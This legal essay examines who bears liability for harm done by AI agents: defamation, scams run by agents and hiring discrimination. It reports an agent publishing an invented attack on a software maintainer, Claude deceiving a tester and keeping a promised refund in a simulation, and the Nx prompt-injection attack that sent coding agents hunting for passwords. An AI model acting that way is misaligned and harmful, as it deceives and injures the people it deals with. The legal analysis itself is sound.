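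In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" does not by itself protect a writer from liability, but that the claimant must point to a statement that can be proved false. The claim that Shambaugh is insecure can't be. American courts also usually treat a harsh conclusion from disclosed facts as opinion. The agent accused him of hypocrisy because matplotlib had accepted his change, which made some code 25 per cent faster, but had refused the agent's, which promised 36 per cent. Readers could check those numbers and the reason he gave for the refusal, and judge whether "gatekeeping" was fair.

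The invented details are a better basis for a claim. Shambaugh would have to identify each one, prove it false, and show that it would make people think less of him, because a harmless mistake isn't defamatory. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes the post as critical and accusatory, with claims that Shambaugh disputed, which is more careful wording than most of the coverage uses. He calls the post defamatory, and parts of it may be, but a court might well dismiss most of the complaint. In many states, statutes that discourage weak suits over public speech would then require him to pay the operator's legal fees.

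Ruth's case is stronger, because her professional body either expelled her for fraud or it didn't.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The nearest precedents concern chatbots and AI search summaries. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). OpenAI first sought dismissal, arguing that ChatGPT was a tool and not a publisher. The court refused, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reported, but OpenAI won in May 2025 before any trial.

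The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), gives three grounds for the Georgia court's ruling against Walters. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he soon learned the story was false. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had admitted that he suffered no damage.

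Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a better claim on all but the second point. Late in 2024, its salespeople noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land. There was no such suit. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google defamed the company.

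Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies over AI-generated statements about him. In April 2025 he sued Meta, whose chatbot had wrongly placed him at the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. They settled four months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, so the case set no precedent. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million because its models had generated statements calling him, among other things, a "child rapist". *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's reply that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and could not name anyone the statements had misled.

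On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge allowed *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) to go ahead. She left the new legal questions for later, according to Claims Journal (2026). One is whether Google deliberately biased its model against Starbuck. He says this allegation came from the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence because a chatbot that makes up crimes could also make up claims about its design. But Starbuck can now try to obtain Google's records.

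A regional court in Munich, Germany, has gone furthest. In May 2026 it ordered Google to stop linking two publishers to subscription traps and fake invoices in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The allegations were actually about a different company, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. PPC Land reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google's system had combined several sources into claims that none of them contained. If Google had been only an intermediary, the publishers would have had nobody to sue. The court also gave no weight to the label marking the text as AI-generated, since casual readers don't check the links. The order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

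MJ Rathbun's post resembles the Munich summaries more than Riehl's conversation. Riehl had agreed to ChatGPT's terms, watched it fail to open the file and could have kept the falsehood from spreading. People who read an agent's blog have accepted no terms and may see no warning, and no human checks the posts before the public sees them. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog, even though the blog identified its author as an AI agent. An operator could still argue that this label should have made readers sceptical.

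### Whose state of mind counts?

A private person in the United States must usually prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The Georgia court held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights because he had a large audience and had chosen to join that debate. Shambaugh is probably a private figure because he became widely known only because of the attack. Under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), defendants cannot create their own defence by making their victim a public figure.

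Shambaugh could therefore argue that the operator was careless to give an agent a public blog, a combative personality and a standing instruction to act without asking. Walters similarly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the program produced false statements, but the court rejected this because it would amount to strict liability. Shambaugh, however, can name an easy precaution, since the operator could have spent a few minutes reading posts about named people before they went online.

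Actual malice would be much harder to prove. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required it to be shown in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for the publication, and would not infer it from the contents of the paper's files alone. If the operator is telling the truth, no person had read MJ Rathbun's post when it went up, so nobody knew that anything in it was false. Knowing in general that agents make things up probably does not amount to serious doubt about a particular sentence. The agent's talk of a "counterattack" would count heavily against a human columnist, but it is as hard to attribute to the operator as the Hugging Face agents' messages are to OpenAI.

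A complaint can change this by alerting someone at the company to the accusation. Starbuck says that he wrote to Google's engineers and lawyers before suing and that Google did nothing. One employee replied that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. If a company lets its model repeat an accusation after such a warning, it looks more like the company doesn't care whether the accusation is true.

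The same reasoning might apply to an operator who leaves a post online. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a defamatory message about a woman on a tavern's lavatory wall. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owner responsible for leaving it there after the woman's husband complained. MJ Rathbun's operator heard within days that people objected to the post. To rely on *Hellar*, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator learned which statements were false, not only that the post was unpopular.

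In English law, a publisher can be liable for defamation without being at fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had to compensate a barrister named Artemus Jones although its writer thought he had made the name up. Fault matters mainly in deciding whether somebody counts as a publisher. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google had not published the snippets in its search results, since no person at Google had chosen the words. An operator could cite that case, but an operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it to post often is closer to a newspaper owner than to a search engine.

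In England, the operator's ignorance of the post could even hurt him. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and an operator who says he never read the post has trouble claiming that he held the opinion in it.

### What did the post cost?

Shambaugh has not reported losing a job or any income. He answered with a post within hours, and says that this has worked "for now". He considers himself unusually well prepared because he already knew how these agents behave, had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and had time to respond. A court might therefore award him little. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), when the subject is of public concern, Americans who prove only negligence can generally recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and damaged standing as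 well as lost money. English claimants must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts and to customers who said why they left. Ruth has lost two clients and should ask them to put their reasons in writing. She will find it harder to show why one company stopped answering her, because people who believe a rumour seldom tell the person it is about.

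### Section 230

GitHub is almost certainly not liable for MJ Rathbun's post because it only stored it, even though it could have removed the post at any time and has far more money than an anonymous hobbyist. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids American courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

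Hosts keep this protection even after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a hoaxer posted advertisements for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. AOL was slow to remove the advertisements after he complained, and he received death threats, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune. Defenders of the rule argue that hosts would otherwise delete anything anybody complained about, true or not. That danger is real, but the rule leaves someone in Shambaugh's position with nobody to sue while the author stays hidden. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court extended the protection to people who repost other people's words.

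The operator has a weaker argument. He could say that the agent supplied the information and that he was merely a user of the service. But the statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity", and software is legally neither. If he instead blames the company whose model composed the sentences, he could still count as a provider himself, because the definition includes anyone responsible "in part" for the content, and he wrote at least some of the instructions that shaped it.

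It is less certain whether Section 230 protects developers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but keeps it if it only offers neutral tools. A developer would argue that its model is a neutral tool, like a word processor, but that argument fails when the user typed nothing about the victim and the model invented the accusation. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, although courts need not follow what legislators say about a law decades later. OpenAI did not rely on the section when it asked the Georgia court to dismiss Walters's suit.

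Shambaugh would also have to find out which developer to sue. The operator switched between several companies' models, and the only record of which model wrote the post may have been in the deleted machine's logs.

### Getting the words removed or corrected

Most victims want the falsehood removed before they want money. Asking the company to remove it is free, but the results vary. Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald. The Munich publishers sent Google a formal letter, which Google's email system redirected to an online form, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, says an AI Overview falsely tied him to criminal offences and lost him a concert. That summary no longer appears, Search Engine Journal reports.

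Asking for a correction can also protect a later claim. Walters could not have won punitive damages in any event, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires for such damages.

American courts rarely order anyone to remove speech before a full trial. Even a judgment against the author may not bind the website that hosts the speech. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and an order for Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court struck down the order against Yelp because of Section 230. Many hosts voluntarily remove a post when they see a judgment, but a victim who cannot find the author will struggle to get one.

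In England, a host can lose its defence if the victim cannot identify the author and the host ignores her complaint. To keep the defence, the host must generally pass the complaint to the author within 48 hours, and take the post down if the author does not respond within about five days. This would help Ruth, since an operator who wants to stay anonymous may not reply. In the EU, hosts lose their immunity if they know about illegal content and fail to act promptly.

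Shambaugh wanted the agent shut down, but he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of the incident. A victim who is thinking of suing should save dated copies of the material before asking anyone to delete it.

### Rectification and erasure in Europe

Under the GDPR, people can require whoever controls the use of their personal data to correct inaccuracies and, in some circumstances, to erase the data, without proving fault or damage. Only human beings have these rights, so they would not help a company like Wolf River. Private individuals who operate agents may claim the exemption for household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it does not cover publishing on the open internet. Operators can also invoke freedom of expression, which is a more persuasive defense for calling someone a "gatekeeper" than for inventing an accusation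 of fraud.

The same court also made some hosts responsible. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an anonymous user of an online marketplace had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace should have checked advertisements containing such sensitive data before publishing them, and could not rely on its immunity as a host. The judgment concerned a marketplace and an especially intimate kind of data, so it may not cover a blog host or an attack on a programmer's character.

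Applying these rights to an AI model is harder. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy requirement and that a small warning about mistakes did not excuse the breach.

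By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb replied that the false data might still be inside the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, shows why it wanted more than a filter. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct that one fact. Blocking answers about a person removes accurate information along with the false statement, which is a poor outcome for a surveyor who wants new clients to find her.

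### Copies and future models

Each remedy reaches only some of the places where a falsehood can end up. A court order binds the defendant but usually not a stranger who copied the post. The GDPR goes somewhat further. A controller that has to erase data it made public must take reasonable steps to notify others using the data, and a search engine may have to stop listing copies in searches for the victim's name if she shows that they are manifestly inaccurate. Delisting leaves the copies online and generally applies only within Europe.

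One falsehood can also lead to others. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article with quotations he had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them and retracted the article. Shambaugh could get a correction because Ars Technica has editors and a reputation to lose, unlike an agent that rewrites the same story on an anonymous blog.

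A developer cannot simply delete the post from a model already trained on it, because training spreads the influence of each text across billions of numbers. The developer can leave the post out of the next training run, filter the model's answers, or give the model better sources to search. Regulators disagree about whether the law requires more. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can object to its answers but cannot demand changes to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded later that year that whether a particular model stores personal data depends on how easily someone could extract that data from it.

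Holmen knew which company to complain to, but Shambaugh would have to write to every developer that might have collected the post, and some don't disclose what they collect. His own four posts may help him more, since a model that searches for his name and finds the accusation will probably find his response too.

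## Who reimburses the victim of a scam run by an agent?

MJ Rathbun published falsehoods about Shambaugh. An agent can also lie to someone directly to get their money, in which case the victim's claim is for fraud rather than defamation. Unlike Shambaugh, the victim can usually also turn to the bank that handled the payment.

Suppose Joan, a retired teacher in Leeds, loses £20,000 because an agent lied to her. A criminal might have set the agent to phone pensioners in voices copied from their children's videos, and it convinced her that her son needed a solicitor. Daniel might instead have told Larkfield's agent to raise money for his cycle-lane campaign, and the agent invented a child who had died on the route. Or an outsider might have hijacked Daniel's agent and sent a false appeal to everyone in his address book, including Joan.

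### Who is liable for the lie?

A criminal who uses an agent to tell a lie is as liable as one who tells it himself. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was offering Claude and other models to people running romance scams. It also described a criminal who had used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The agent did more of the work in the second case, though that was extortion rather than fraud. Joan's difficulty is finding such criminals and getting them to pay.

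If Daniel's agent made up the dead child, no human lied. Similarly, Claude deceived the software maintainer in the UK test, though the institute running it did not want to deceive him. In a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided to keep the money. The same behaviour would cost a real customer money. The hardest question in the three cases is whether Daniel is liable for this kind of lie.

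Hijackers often use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In August 2025 attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular tool for building software, that prompted AI agents on developers' machines to search for passwords and keys. The attack targeted the agents' own users, but stolen passwords can open other people's systems too. A hijacker who deceives Joan is liable to her for fraud. Daniel is liable at most for carelessness, and a claim against him would face both the rule against recovering pure economic loss and the general rule that people need not prevent strangers' crimes. The UK taskforce's idea of a "source of danger" might overcome the second rule, but not the first.

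### Deceit needs a dishonest person

Deceit is the tort of causing loss by a lie. In England, the victim must prove that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the victim to act on it. The victim must also have lost money by acting on it. Under *Doyle v Olby* (1969), the victim can recover all direct losses, even unforeseeable ones.

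The requirement of knowledge comes from *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a Plymouth tram company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, when it still needed the Board of Trade's consent. The Board largely refused, and the company failed. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable, because they had honestly believed what they said. American courts also require knowledge or recklessness.

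A principal, meaning someone on whose behalf another person acts, can be liable for that person's lies without knowing about them. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing over two cottages and kept the proceeds. The firm had to compensate her because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients on its behalf. But a fraud claim requires that somebody was dishonest. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent praised a bungalow in good faith. The owner knew about the subsidence but didn't know what the agent had said. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement.

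Daniel is in a better position than that owner because he knew nothing about the scam. His agent may have noted in its log that the child was invented. A note like that from a human fundraiser would be close to a confession, but in law a program has no dishonesty of its own to pass on to Daniel. A court could treat the agent's words as his, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, but that tribunal found the airline careless, not fraudulent. A court could instead look at what the programmers knew, as in *Quoine*, but that would not help Joan either, because nobody at Larkfield had heard of the campaign.

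The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should judge AI by objective standards, since it has no intentions, and should hold the people who use it responsible. This would be a sensible way to decide who pays, but it fits deceit badly, because finding someone liable for deceit means calling him a cheat, and Daniel was only lazy. He would deserve to be called one if he had caught the agent inventing stories and let it continue, since he would then not have cared whether the next one was true.

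Joan may not need to prove deceit if the campaign still has her money. English courts can undo a gift made because of a sufficiently serious mistake, even if the recipient was honest, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Pitt v Holt* (2013). Daniel might have a defence if he had already spent the money in good faith. This route is no use against a criminal, who will have moved the money within minutes.

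### Why victims turn to their bank

Joan's bank has money, a known address and a record of the payment. It also has a contract with her, so she is no longer a complete outsider when she asks it for help. But she told the bank to make the payment, which is an obstacle to getting her money back. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money herself.

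English judges have refused to make banks liable for failing to stop a payment that a scammed customer ordered herself. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to have Barclays send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have realised something was wrong. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), as the law firm Travers Smith explains, the Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question instructions she gave it herself. She was left only with the claim that Barclays had been slow in trying to recall the money. An older line of cases does require a bank to question a payment when someone acting for a customer seems to be stealing from that customer. Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* describes Lord Leggatt's view that those cases applied the ordinary law of agency, so they could not help a customer who gave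 the order personally.

Parliament had already chosen another solution, and since 7 October 2024 payment firms have had to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud whether or not the firm was at fault. The victim's bank pays her, then collects half from the bank that received the money. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It covers payments into another person's UK account made by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the two main British systems for bank transfers. Victims normally have 13 months to claim.

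The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning without good reason. Neither the negligence exception nor the deduction applies if the customer's vulnerability made her less able to protect herself.

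By March 2026 victims had recovered £316 million, 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five working days and rejected only 3 per cent because the customer had been careless. These figures leave out the many losses that the scheme does not cover. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that victims recovered 65 per cent in the first half of 2026, based on figures from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, that include international payments and larger companies. Philipp would get nothing under the new rules because her money went abroad.

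Joan's claim under the scheme is the same whether she spoke to a criminal or to a criminal's agent. The same is true of a hijacked agent, as long as the money went to a British account. Her claim is weaker if Daniel's own agent invented the dead child. The statute behind the scheme applies to payments that follow "fraud or dishonesty", and banks can reject a claim that is really a civil dispute between the payer and the recipient. A bank could say that Daniel was honest and that Joan should take the matter up with him. Her claim for reimbursement could therefore fail for the same reason as her claim in deceit, which is that nobody had a guilty mind. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulator plans a formal consultation on the scheme in December 2026, which would be a good time to settle the point.

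### The European reform

In the EU, banks must generally refund only payments that the customer did not authorise, and must do so quickly. A Polish bank's customer typed her login details into a fake website, and a thief used them to transfer about €700. In October 2026 the EU's highest court held that the bank had to refund her at once, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Payment services*, 2026). The bank could then try to prove negligence and reclaim the money. These rules would not help Joan, because she made the transfer herself.

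A new Payment Services Regulation will extend refunds to some authorised payments, but only if the fraudster posed as the victim's own bank. According to the Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the victim must be a consumer, tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 working days to refund the full amount or explain in writing why it suspects the victim of fraud or gross negligence. Under the Council of the EU's compromise text, countries must be able to fine firms that pay late, and the maximum fine must be at least 10 per cent of annual turnover.

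The new rule would cover an agent that imitates Joan's bank but not one that imitates her son. Voice cloning makes this distinction strange, since many people would recognise a relative's voice and few would recognise a bank clerk's. The distinction makes more sense given what banks can control, because they can at least work with phone companies to stop criminals from faking the banks' numbers.

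The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to none. A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The refund rule will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably from late 2028. Until then, customers will continue to bear much of the cost. In Ireland, they bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment firms recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

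### The same £20,000 in Britain and America

In the version where a criminal's agent imitates Joan's son, she sends £20,000 by Faster Payments to an account at another British bank and reports it the next morning. Her bank must pay her at least £19,900, usually within five working days, unless it can show that she was grossly negligent. It recovers half from the receiving bank, so each bears £9,950. Joan does not have to find the criminal or show that an agent was involved.

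Now suppose Joan lives in Ohio and wires the same amount in dollars. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, meaning those someone else initiated without the consumer's authority. Joan initiated this one, and the Act largely excludes wires anyway. Her bank owes her nothing for following her instructions. It may ask the receiving bank to return the money, but if the criminal has emptied the account, she loses all of it.

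The receiving bank usually isn't liable either. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a business had sent more than $550,000 to a scammer's account, believing it was paying a supplier. A federal appeals court held that the credit union that received the money was not liable, because it did not actually know that the name and account number didn't match. In Britain, the receiving bank would owe half of Joan's refund even if it knew nothing about the scam.

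American victims are better protected if the thief makes the transfer. If the agent had tricked Joan into giving up her password and the criminal had then used her banking app, the payment would have been unauthorised. She would normally have lost no more than $50, provided she reported it within two business days. Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, also requires its members to refund some customers deceived by impostors, but its rules cover people who pose as banks, government agencies or companies, not those who pose as a customer's son.

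Congress is discussing a different problem, which is who pays when an agent makes a purchase its user did not authorise. At a House hearing on 2 December, the payments company FIS said that existing payment rules should decide this, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). That might protect Daniel from his own agent, but Joan approved her payment. Whatever the rules, a victim should tell her bank immediately. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), the recovery rate was 22 percentage points higher for people who reported to a bank than for those who reported elsewhere. Some of that gap may be because people go to the bank when they have a good chance of a refund.

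### Should developers and platforms share the cost?

British banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. UK Finance reports that 58 per cent of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and another 16 per cent over phone networks. It wants tougher duties for those companies, possibly including payments towards fraud prevention. The banks have an obvious interest in this change, but a platform that sells advertising to a scammer earns money from the scam and currently owes nothing under the reimbursement scheme.

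Under the EU's reform, a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after being told about it will have to repay banks that have refunded the victims, according to the law firm Linklaters. This helps victims only indirectly, since the bank must refund them first. The reform also does not mention the company whose model wrote the advertisement or made the phone call.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closer to including developers. Its impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids people to pose as a business or a government body. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had held that the agency could not use its usual legal route to recover victims' money in court. The rule lets the FTC ask a judge for refunds again when a scammer breaks it. Victims cannot sue under the rule themselves, so they depend on the agency to choose their case.

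In February 2024 the FTC proposed two additions. One would cover the impersonation of individuals, such as Joan's son. The other would make a company liable for supplying goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation. The agency said such a company could be an AI platform. It had not adopted either addition when the administration changed in January 2025.

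The strongest objection is that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot police every use. A request for a polite email about a late payment looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a thief. If Larkfield had to pay for every fraud, it might refuse to help honest people write to their customers. American courts have some sympathy for this argument. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services they offered everyone else.

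In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, an AI writing service. The agency said that the service produced detailed customer reviews with little connection to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. Two commissioners dissented, objecting to punishing a company for a tool that others might misuse. The agency, under new leadership, cancelled the settlement order in December 2025.

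Supporters of the extension can reply that a developer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know, as with negligent entrustment, so it would not have to police everything. Developers also know more than the objection suggests. For example, Anthropic could describe the extortionist's methods because it had studied how he used its service, and it banned his accounts.

Experience with British banks supports sharing the cost more widely. They cannot recognise every scam either, yet they now pay for most of those the scheme covers. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that reviewed the scheme, estimated that it had reduced losses by £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that customers became reckless or that firms left the market, both of which some had predicted. Making companies pay evidently led them to take new precautions.

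The comparison with banks works better for platforms and for developers that run their models on their own servers than for developers that publish models for anyone to download. A criminal can run a downloaded model at home, where its developer cannot see how it is used or close an account. Joan's bank can tell from its records which bank received her money, but she cannot tell from a phone call which company's model she was talking to.

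## What can a person do when an agent refuses them a job, a home or a service?

Joan at least knew that somebody had called her. When an agent turns people down for a job, a home or a loan, they may not know it was involved, because they hear only from the business they applied to.

Suppose Elena, a 54-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio, applies for a hospital job at eleven at night. The hospital screens applicants with an agent rented from a company called Larkfield. Forty minutes later, Elena receives a rejection email. She has no contract with Larkfield, and the email doesn't mention the company. Tenants and borrowers are often in the same position, since landlords and lenders buy scores from companies that their applicants have never heard of.

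American and English employers can generally reject an applicant for a bad reason or no reason, unless a statute forbids that reason. The statutes most likely to help Elena are anti-discrimination laws, which cover traits such as age, race, sex and disability.

### Neutral rules with unequal results

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for jobs that people had long done well without either. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The US Supreme Court held them unlawful, although nobody had proved that the company meant to discriminate. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without a good enough reason. British and EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination.

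Say the hospital receives 1,000 applications, 400 of them from people over 40. Larkfield's agent passes 60 of the older applicants (15 per cent) and 180 of the 600 younger ones (30 per cent). Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for race and sex in 1978, and lawyers often borrow it for age. Under this rule, a gap is suspicious if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the other's rate. Four-fifths of 30 per cent is 24 per cent, so at least 96 older applicants would have had to pass to meet the threshold.

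The hospital could still defend its use of the agent. In a race or sex case, it would have to show that the screening was related to the job and necessary for the business. Age cases are easier for employers, who need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Favouring applicants who have used the hospital's accounting software may be reasonable, but marking down anyone who graduated before 2000 probably isn't.

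Elena doesn't have to show that anyone intended to reject older people. A program's lack of intentions can defeat claims for hacking and fraud, but it wouldn't defeat hers. However, American job applicants who prove only disparate impact can usually claim lost pay but not compensation for distress, and they may have to share that pay with other rejected applicants. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), a federal appeals court held that eight firefighters passed over for two promotions should divide the value of those two promotions, rather than each receive the value of a full promotion. Elena would be one of dozens of people sharing the pay for one bookkeeping job, so a lawyer would want a much larger group of clients.

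### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

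Mobley sued Workday in 2023 but did not sue the employers. A hundred rejections through the same software might reveal a pattern, even if each company's single rejection proves very little. Workday answered that the federal statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of that argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another, so the agent was Workday, not its software. Lin held that a vendor becomes an employer's agent if the employer hands over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. This applies whether the vendor uses people or a program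 to do the work.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the definition to prevent that.

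Lin's rule does not cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the rule does not cover the spreadsheet's maker, because it took no part in the decision. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

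For Elena, the ruling has much the same effect as *MacPherson*. Larkfield owes her a duty because of the job it does for the hospital, whatever their contract says. California's Supreme Court had reached a similar result under state law in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), where a company that ran medical screenings for employers had asked applicants intrusive health questions. Lin's order is less secure because it is one trial judge's decision and rests on the assumption that Mobley's allegations were true.

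### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley bring his age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 who chose to join. The employers and jobs differed, but Lin saw a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

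Lin has since ruled for the applicants on several disputed points. In March 2026 she held that the age statute protects job applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts have held that this protection covers only existing employees (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends (Law360, 2026).

In June the judge also allowed claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a disability claim also survived. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications.

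The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over the test data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. Workday probably won't be able to use the tests in its defense unless it discloses the data, since American courts generally don't let a company rely at trial on evidence it has withheld as privileged.

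On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to allow nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, because each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

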